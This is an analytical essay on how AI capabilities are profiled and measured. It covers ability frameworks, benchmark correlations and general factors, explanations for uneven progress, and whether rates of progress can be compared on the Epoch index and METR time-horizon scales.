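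The two lists divide up intelligence quite differently. The older one, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives mathematics and literacy a fifth of the total. It has a separate domain for speed but not for metacognition or attention. Burnell and colleagues don't treat mathematics or literacy as separate faculties, and they place knowledge of the world under memory. They measure speed separately from these faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A model that excelled at mathematics but had little sense of what it didn't know would probably look better on the older list.

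They also propose a different way of scoring. Testers would keep the tasks private, so that no developer could train a model on the answers, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's score on each of the ten faculties would be the percentage of these people it outperforms, and the scores would not be combined into a total.

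A system above the human median on all ten faculties would be much more accomplished than the median person. If the faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

Burnell and colleagues give profiles of three hypothetical systems, each scored on ten faculties. The first has marked weaknesses, the second beats the human median in every faculty, and the third beats everyone in the sample in every faculty. Scoring real systems this way would need tests that don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of the faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition).

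Google DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), graded systems by performance, meaning how well they do tasks, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do. It treated autonomy, or how independently people let a system act, separately. The framework didn't specify which abilities to test, and the newer list of ten faculties is meant to do that. The list doesn't include autonomy, and it also leaves propensities, such as willingness to take risks, for separate study.

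### Whether tools count

AI developers have found ways to work around language models' poor memory. A model can take in a long stretch of text at once, called its context window, so users paste in everything it needs to know, sometimes an entire codebase. Developers also connect models to search tools that look up facts the models would otherwise get wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. A long context window is an expensive substitute for memory, and in their view it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the model alone wouldn't reflect how people use it. They acknowledge that this is awkward,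 like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

A chatbot that saves notes about each user and looks them up later might score zero on memory storage with a group that tests only the model's underlying ability, and respectably with a group that counts its tools. Someone deciding whether to give a system a particular job needs to know what it can do with its tools. Testing the underlying ability is better for predicting when a workaround will stop working. A profile should at least state which of the two it reports, because otherwise the same model could seem to have gained a memory when only the testing policy had changed.

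### Rating the whole field

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates the state of the art in AI instead of individual systems. It released a trial version of nine scales in June 2025. Seven cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other two, robotic intelligence and manipulation, cover physical abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude. The OECD's technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness that is not in the released set.

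On each of the OECD's nine scales, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 means full human equivalence. The OECD placed current AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. Models such as GPT-4o received a 3 for language, according to *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a summary by the digital-governance project CADE. Hallucinations and a limited ability to keep learning kept them from scoring a 4.

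This profile looks far flatter than GPT-5's, but the difference is weak evidence about AI because five broad levels leave little room for variation and the scales don't share a standard. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Formal tests are also scarce for abilities such as creativity and social interaction, so experts use their judgment where tests are lacking, much as they do in V-Dem's ratings of democracy.

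Language models, robots and older rule-based programs all count towards the nine ratings, so the ratings don't describe any single machine. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine specialised systems could together reach it without any of them being general. *Levels of AGI* does require generality in one system, though the OECD objects, with some justification, that the paper's top grade of outperforming "100% of humans" is hard to measure in practice.

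The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, before GPT-5 existed. It planned a first update for early 2026. A notice on a European Commission site lists keeping the indicators current as one of the project's two priorities for 2026.

There is no overall score across the nine scales. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*, a paper from May 2026, uses the ratings in an index of the gap between what AI can do and what a given occupation requires, so the same AI profile gives a different number for each occupation. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work.

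### Working backwards from benchmark results

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) also matched AI profiles to jobs, but they estimated the profiles from models' answers to existing benchmark questions. They explain the idea with the example of a high jumper. Knowing she can clear two metres is more useful than knowing she cleared 85 percent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

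To find the height of each bar, the researchers had two language models rate more than 19,000 questions from 22 benchmarks, scoring from 0 to 5 how much of each ability a question demanded. They started with 18 abilities and dropped two, including prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the raters' judgments didn't agree. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, since questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the rest too. A statistical model then estimated the level of each ability from the questions that six Google and OpenAI models got right and wrong.

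| Ability | Average estimate for the six models | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (of particular events) | 3.23 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (using objects to bring about effects) | 1.22 | 57% |
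| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of view) | 0.29 | 46% |

One unit in the middle column corresponds to one level of demand. The raw percentages are fairly similar because most questions require many abilities at once, and the large differences appear only after the statistical model separates the abilities.

All six models had similarly shaped profiles, with knowledge, language and social understanding near the top. Prunty and colleagues conclude that current systems are weakest at planning and at reasoning about objects. But they defined the demand levels separately for each ability, so the scales may not be comparable. An error of one or two levels couldn't explain the gap of more than five levels between semantic memory and object permanence, but it could easily change the order of the abilities in between. The three lowest estimates are also for the abilities that the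 statistical model separated least well from the others.

Comparing different models on the same ability avoids the problem of unequal scales. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning and the next-best model scored 2.37, while the six models differed much less in knowledge and language. This suggests the stronger models lead mainly in planning and control. But the questions were almost all text, and the models worked without the tools and external memory that many deployed systems have.

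In the other half of the study, 410 employees in six fields of work each chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to carry out learned actions) ranked near the top for almost every activity. Because the activities needed such similar abilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18.

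These points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it a task requires. A job can depend on an ability but need it only at a basic level. The suitability scores therefore rank the models but don't estimate any model's chance of success. Employees also rarely chose object permanence. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people may overlook abilities they use automatically, and an employer can take these abilities for granted in a person but not in a machine.

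### Costs as further attributes

GPT-5's full marks for mathematics do not reflect how long it took, how much computation it used or whether anyone had to check its answers. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) argues that any account of progress should include such resources. The paper lists data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort (including oversight), computation, network facilities and time.

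A user who can put a price on all of these can compare systems by benefit minus total cost. Users often can't do this, or they disagree about the prices. Some comparisons are still possible, as three invented systems show.

| System | Correct answers | Human checking per 100 answers | Computing cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60 minutes | $8 |
| B | 90% | 20 minutes | $5 |
| C | 88% | 30 minutes | $6 |

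Nobody has a reason to choose C, because B is better in every column. The choice between A and B depends on how much the user values accuracy compared with time and money. A and B form what economists call the Pareto surface, the set of options that no other option beats or matches on everything. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count an advance as progress if it expands this surface. A new system with 90 percent accuracy, five minutes of checking and a $5 computing cost would qualify, even though the best accuracy would still be 95 percent. They plotted the error rates and power consumption of systems from 22 papers on recognising handwritten digits, and most of the systems were not on the surface.

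It also matters who supplies the resources a system needs, and how often. Some early speech recognition systems needed hours of adjustment for each new user. Later ones didn't, which saves a great deal of time across thousands of users even if accuracy stays the same. A company that replaces its call centre staff with an automated menu may save money while its customers lose time. The company's accounts would show an improvement, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would also count the customers' time.

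### Does a human yardstick make AI look jagged?

Almost all of these lists start from human abilities, and a scale marked against people tends to make people look even and anything else look uneven. Rescaling the ten domains so that GPT-5 scored 10 on each would make the human profile look uneven instead. An adult with full marks on the original scale would score about 11 for knowledge, 14 for reasoning and 25 for working memory, and would have no finite score for memory storage, because GPT-5 scored zero there on the original scale.

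The amount of jaggedness in AI capability depends on the yardstick, so a claim that AI is far more uneven than people partly reflects the decision to measure it against them. Specific gaps depend less on the yardstick. A model that can't recall yesterday's conversation scores zero on that task in any units, and the choice of yardstick only affects whether anyone thinks to test for it.

Measuring AI against humans can also make its capabilities look *less* uneven than they are. Prunty and colleagues note that current language models know far more facts than any individual person, but Hendrycks and colleagues cap the knowledge score at 10 points. Human-based measures leave out abilities that have no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some such abilities, and the OECD may add them to later versions of its scales.

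A more serious worry is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Psychological tests are short and widely published, so a model may have seen the questions, or close copies, in training. It could then pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising the pattern, but fail in an unfamiliar situation. This is mostly a reason to doubt high scores, though Burnell and colleagues point out that an odd test format can also make a system seem less capable than it is.

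Machines may also do a job without the abilities people need for it. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, while AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching. A model's low planning score might therefore be a poor guide to how well it writes code. They conclude that only results from actual use can show where ability requirements based on human workers are misleading for AI.

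The OECD gives practical reasons for measuring AI against human abilities. Human abilities change slowly, whereas AI can quickly overtake a benchmark that has no human baseline, and policymakers want to know how AI affects the work people do now. The comparison is right for that purpose, provided someone checks it against results on the job. It is much less suitable for finding out how an AI system's own abilities are related, because the domains of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory come from patterns in human test scores, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

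## Do AI capabilities advance together or separately?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

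But individual models have very uneven profiles. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. This is compatible with scores being correlated across models, because a model can outscore other models on most tests and still do much better on some tests than on others.

### Why correlation doesn't imply equal pace

Here is an invented series of models with two scores each.

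| Year | Mathematics | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 30 | 10 |
| 2025 | 60 | 20 |
| 2026 | 90 | 30 |

The mathematics score is always three times the planning score, so their correlation is exactly 1. Yet the mathematics score has risen 75 points and the planning score only 25, so the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 60.

Researchers who study correlations usually first rescale every benchmark to the same average and spread. In this example, that would make the two columns identical and erase the difference in pace. An ability that no model has would drop out of the analysis, because a column of zeros can't correlate with anything. If every model scored zero on memory storage for the next ten years, the correlations among the other abilities could stay just as high.

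*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ideas 30 versions of 19 models could produce before repeating themselves or losing coherence, both on general questions and on 155 scientific ones. The two counts correlated at 0.76, but the best-fitting line through zero rose by only 0.46 scientific ideas for each extra general idea. Mathur and colleagues note that scientific ideas may be harder to find, or that the scientific questions they used may have been harder. The models also ranked differently on the two sets of questions. Anthropic's models did better on the scientific questions than their general scores suggested, while OpenAI's seemed to level off.

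### How many dimensions are there?

Researchers use factor analysis and a related technique, principal component analysis, to find a small number of *latent variables*, which are quantities they can't observe directly but can estimate from the pattern of many scores. If one of these variables accounts for most of the differences between models, researchers often call it general capability.

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors behind their scores: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, meaning the prediction of the next piece of text. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The factors fitted the data poorly, which is common with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way.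 Eight of the 29 models came from one company, Cohere, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers far more models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 from a public repository and removed near-copies, which left 591. Every pair of their 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. One general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

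Some of this difference between models and people probably comes from better measurement. A test for models can have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so random error weakens the correlations less. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two short tests that drew on the same set of elementary mathematics questions, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the abilities are separate. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human battery, with nothing on spatial ability, which may have made the general factor look stronger.

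Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, offer an explanation for part of the pattern. They studied 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. The main component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in the models' scores on eight benchmarks, and three components together accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, a model's score on the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used to train it, though families differed in how much capability they got from the same amount of computation. A sample that mixes small and large models will show strong correlations between benchmark scores because the large models were trained with more computation, which improves nearly every score.

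Ruan and colleagues also used these components to accurately predict, from the results of weaker models, how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a model to act over several steps. This is better evidence for a small number of shared abilities than the components explaining a high percentage of the variation, because the prediction could have failed.

Two more recent studies use data from Artificial Analysis, which runs a public leaderboard of AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the newest replication, uses a snapshot from 6 July 2026. The snapshot contains 421 usable configurations, since one model can appear at several effort settings, but the main results depend on the only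 96 that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

After rescaling, each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The first component in Zhu's data accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79 percent, and the second accounts for 0.91. The second component would be below 1.57 about 95 percent of the time in a table of random numbers of the same size, so by this standard only the first is distinguishable from chance.

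| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% | Two, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One, for knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Two smaller ones; about 97% for all three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
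| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% | None by the chosen rule |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different tests and methods. The number of dimensions a study finds also depends on its rule for deciding which ones count. Zhu cites Maimon and colleagues, who used a more permissive rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

A dimension too small to count under such a rule can still be useful. Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's data imitate paid work or tasks with several steps, and they didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu tried to predict each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. This improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, and most of the other eight benchmarks showed a similar one. However, the improvement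 appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. There seems to be some structure beyond general capability, but this test doesn't show that it is specific to paid work.

### The effect of comparing old and new models

Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would be much weaker. Samples of AI models that span several years have the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Those two models would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

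Zhu tried to separate the general factor from this shared trend. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this change is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. It is also unclear what the adjustment removed, because newer models really are better, and some of that improvement may come from a general ability.

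Model size can have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size on another leaderboard, and according to Zhu the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. These correlations are still substantial, but for someone choosing between two models released in the same month, a single ranking is likely to be less informative than the figures in the table suggest.

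### What the general dimension leaves out

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images, but finds that the single number still predicts benchmark scores well.

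Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. The first component, general capability, captured about half of the variation in the data behind the index, and the second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

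Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude's scores in each field with its general score. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, had an advantage in software engineering, but the weakness in mathematics may be fading. The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

These comparisons show which models are relatively strong in a field, but not which field is advancing faster, because Epoch AI scales its indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to the level of the general index. If every model's mathematical ability began improving twice as fast, each model would look about as strong relative to the others as before.

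Scores on different benchmarks would rise at different speeds even if they all depended on a single underlying ability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI draws a curve showing the score it expects from a model at each level of the general capability index. A small rise in general capability can take models from low marks to nearly full marks where the curve is steep, but adds only a few points where it is shallow. When scores on a benchmark stall, models may therefore lack a separate ability that it requires, or they may just need more general capability.

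Better evidence that abilities themselves can move separately comes from changes that affect them differently. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, scores on the general factor rose with model size up to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while scores on a separate factor for knowledge and reading stopped rising at around 15 to 20 billion. In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This suggests that a change in training can improve one ability while weakening another. However, both studies compare different models, so other differences between those models could explain the results.

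### Proposed causes of unevenness

Developers may work harder on some abilities than on others. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so any real improvement helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers have the money to build them.

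AI capabilities may advance together because they share an underlying general ability, or only because developers work on many of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports it, although such training could still carry over well to other tasks. This matters for forecasting because, under the second explanation, progress would become uneven or slow down if developers could no longer afford to work on everything at once.

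Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. Scores that still rose with general capability would support the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what a model has seen in training. A new benchmark also gets more attention when leading models do badly on it, which creates a selection problem.

Another possible cause is that some answers are easier to check than others. During training, a computer can run a program or compare a number with the correct result millions of times, but it can't easily tell whether a business plan is good. On this view, mathematics and coding should advance faster than work that needs human judgment. The creativity study gives some reason to think the gains extend beyond those fields. When Mathur and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering, its average rose from about 18 scientific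 ideas per question to between 31 and 35, although none of the questions had a single correct answer. However, another AI model judged whether the ideas were coherent, and an idea needed only 15 points out of 100 to pass, so the increase is little evidence that the ideas were good.

A system may also lack a mechanism that an ability requires. More training on text, for example, would not have raised GPT-4's scores of zero for vision and hearing. Memory storage may be a similar case, if current systems have no good way to retain what they learn from recent experience. An ability that developers have merely neglected should improve gradually once they train for it, but if a mechanism is missing, the score should stay near zero until someone changes the design, and may then rise quickly.

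### A formal theory of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to put the explanation about effort into mathematical form. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each of which aims to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the model's error on its training objective. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), *η* the size of the step and *Cᵢ* the model's level on ability *i*. The gain in that ability from one step is then approximately

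−*η*⟨∇*Cᵢ*, *g*⟩.

Training improves an ability substantially when the changes that reduce the loss also improve that ability, and hardly at all when the two are unrelated. An ability that the training objective barely rewards will therefore grow slowly, unless work on something else also improves it.

Shu and Wei define an ability's "energy" share as its share of these gains at each step, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. They add up the shares over the whole of training, giving more weight to larger steps, and call the total *Wᵢ*. Jaggedness, *J*, is the variance of the abilities' total gains. Their main theorem states that

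*J* ≥ *α*² × variance of *W* − *K*,

where *α* is the smallest gain that a unit of energy can produce and *K* is an error term that shrinks as the steps get smaller. In words, if training distributes its energy unevenly, abilities must improve unevenly.

If a unit of energy always produced the same gain, the theorem would be true almost by definition, because energy is itself a share of gains. But the theory allows the gain per unit to vary between *α* and a larger number, *β*, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose training first uses two units on writing, each producing a gain of 1, and then one unit on mathematics, producing a gain of 2. Both abilities have gained 2, so jaggedness is zero. But the energies were 2 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, so under the theorem, with *α* equal to 1 and no error term, jaggedness should be at least 0.25.

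The proof wrongly infers a minimum difference between the gains from a minimum for each gain. If one person has at least £10 and another has at least £20, they may still have the same amount of money. A weaker version of the result does hold. Ignoring the error term, an ability that receives more than *β*/*α* times as much energy as another must gain more. In the example, it would need more than twice as much energy.

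A second theorem shows that, with a fixed training budget, giving more energy to one ability lowers the gain that the theory can guarantee for the others. Their actual gains need not fall, because the same change to the parameters can improve several abilities at once. Shu and Wei call this coupling and accept that it can reduce or remove the trade-off.

The theory also assumes that no ability under study gets worse during training, so it does not cover the kind of loss that the 2023 study hinted at for language modelling. The theory does not specify which abilities to include or what units to measure them in, and both choices affect the amount of jaggedness.

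Shu and Wei report no experiments, and their only worked example is a linear model with two abilities, but they make five testable predictions. For example, an uneven distribution of energy early in training should predict later unevenness better than model size does, and adding a training objective for a neglected ability should revive it. Coupling may be the most useful thing to measure, because seemingly unrelated abilities would have to be strongly coupled in Epoch AI's deep world, whereas we would expect weak coupling in the contingent world.

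## Can rates of progress on different scales be compared?

Saying that one attribute advances faster than another requires a unit that means the same thing for both, and percentages on two different tests don't provide one. In the invented series of models whose scores correlated perfectly, mathematics rose by 75 points and planning by 25. This doesn't show that mathematics advanced three times as fast, because the same models might have gained only 25 points on a harder mathematics test.

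### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an *interval* scale, one unit means the same amount of difference everywhere, so warming from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming from 20 to 21. But 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so we can say that a 10-metre rope is twice as long as a 5-metre one.

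An ordinal scale can show that something has improved, but showing that the improvement is speeding up takes at least an interval scale. Interval scales still don't allow comparisons between different attributes. If a greenhouse warms by 5 degrees while a plant inside it grows by 5 centimetres, we can't say which changed faster, because degrees and centimetres are different kinds of unit. Ratio scales allow comparisons of percentage growth, but the result depends on which quantity we measure. A solid cube whose sides double in length becomes eight times as heavy, so it grows by 100 percent in length and 700 percent in weight.

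Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test has 50 percent more marks than someone who gets 4, but isn't 50 percent better at mathematics. Lewis separates the connection between a score and the ability tested from the connection between that ability and what people care about. Loose connections are enough to suggest which of two models is better, but both connections have to be almost exact to show how much better it is.

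A runner's time over 100 metres is a nearly exact measure of sprinting ability but a loose measure of football ability, since speed helps but a player who runs 10 percent faster isn't 10 percent better. The value of an extra point can also change along the scale. An autopilot may be useless until it has eliminated the last fraction of a percent of its errors, whereas a system that makes scientific discoveries could be valuable even if it rarely succeeds.

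Ratings based on contests have a real unit because they reflect the odds of winning. In chess, a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should take about 64 percent of the points between them, whatever their ratings. But the size of a rating gap also depends on how sharply the contest separates the contestants. Suppose one job applicant is 10 percent more productive than another. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will nearly always hire the better applicant, while one who notices only differences of 50 percent or more will often hire the worse one. A rating based on job offers would put the two applicants far apart in the first case and close together in the second. By the same reasoning, a model that wins 999 out of 1,000 coding contests against another model needn't be a thousand times better at coding.

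### Where the Epoch index gets its unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from this equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, which is its value on the index, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as capability increases. The logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

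The slope corrects for one distortion, which is that the same gain in capability raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML, which has models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Both rises correspond to the same 10-point gain on the index, though someone looking only at the scores might conclude that puzzle-solving was advancing more than twice as fast as coding.

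The capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. So Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An arbitrary zero and unit are harmless in themselves, as they are in Celsius.

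It is harder to tell whether a unit means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts a score of 27 percent for a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 percent for a model level with it and 88 percent for a model two units above. A rise from 27 to 50 percent therefore counts as one unit, and a rise from 27 to 88 percent counts as three. These counts depend on the choice of curve. If a straight line were used instead, with the rise from 27 to 50 percent still set to one unit, the rise from 27 to 88 percent would count as about 2.65.

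| Rise in score | Units on a logistic curve | Units on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 27% to 88% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Going from 88 to 95 percent is as big an advance as going from 27 to 50 on the logistic curve, but less than a third as big on the straight line. The available scores don't show which is right. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the line fitted the data about equally well.

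Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because it affects comparisons between particular upgrades more than the overall trend. Even replacing every index value with the model's rank would produce a similar trend, since ranks and values correlate at about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of speed, because a developer could make progress look a hundred times faster by releasing one improvement as a hundred small ones.

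According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. An early version of the index gave GPT-3 a value of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, which makes the second jump over 60 percent larger than the first. Yet many people found the second jump less impressive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the values for early models are unreliable, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change seem gradual. Lewis thinks there was never any reason to expect the unit to match people's impressions. Because impressions are a poor standard, the mismatch doesn't prove the index wrong, but it does count against Epoch AI's interpretation of the unit.

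Psychologists have a stricter model, the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, so the unit has a definite meaning. To use the Rasch model, testers would have to find questions with equal slopes, and the unit would still describe success at answering questions, which is Lewis's second step again. If testers drop all assumptions about the shape of the curves, they can use almost any data, but they learn only how the AI models rank.

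### How new benchmarks can create or hide acceleration

Suppose that AI models' knowledge improves steadily by 10 units a year and their reasoning by 20. Until 2024 most benchmarks test knowledge, so an index built from them rises by about 10 a year. Then testers notice that reasoning questions better distinguish the newest models. They write mostly reasoning benchmarks, and the index starts rising by about 20 a year, although neither ability is improving faster than before.

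A real acceleration can go unnoticed in the same way. If both abilities began improving twice as fast just as testers switched from testing reasoning to testing knowledge, the index would keep rising by 20 a year.

Lewis suspects that the first of these happened to the Epoch index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Around that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and testers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no acceleration.

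Epoch AI's equation allows some benchmarks to be steeper than others, but it assumes that they all measure a single ability and that their curves have the same basic shape. If newer benchmarks measure a somewhat different mixture of abilities, that change can appear in the index as a change in the speed of progress.

This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Lewis admits that the same pattern would appear if the models really had sped up and the benchmarks happened to get steeper. Older benchmarks might also have shallow estimated slopes only because recent models score close to full marks on them, which leaves little information about the middle of the curve. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. So the average rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but this check can't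 show whether the overall mix of benchmarks shifted in 2024.

Another reason to be careful about the acceleration is that the paper's method for detecting speed-ups found them in an average of 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

### Time horizons as a second scale

METR's time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, minutes of skilled human work. Progress also seems very different on the two measures, since time horizons have grown exponentially while the Epoch index has risen roughly linearly.

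Most of the difference comes from how the two scales are drawn. METR models a system's chance of completing a task with nearly the same equation as Epoch AI:

chance of success = *σ*(*α*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person and *h* is the system's 50 percent horizon. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, so equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by the same factor. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If models gain 15 points a year, their horizon doubles three times a year, going from 1 hour to 8 hours after one year and 64 after two. The same progress looks steady on a chart of index scores and accelerating on a chart of horizons.

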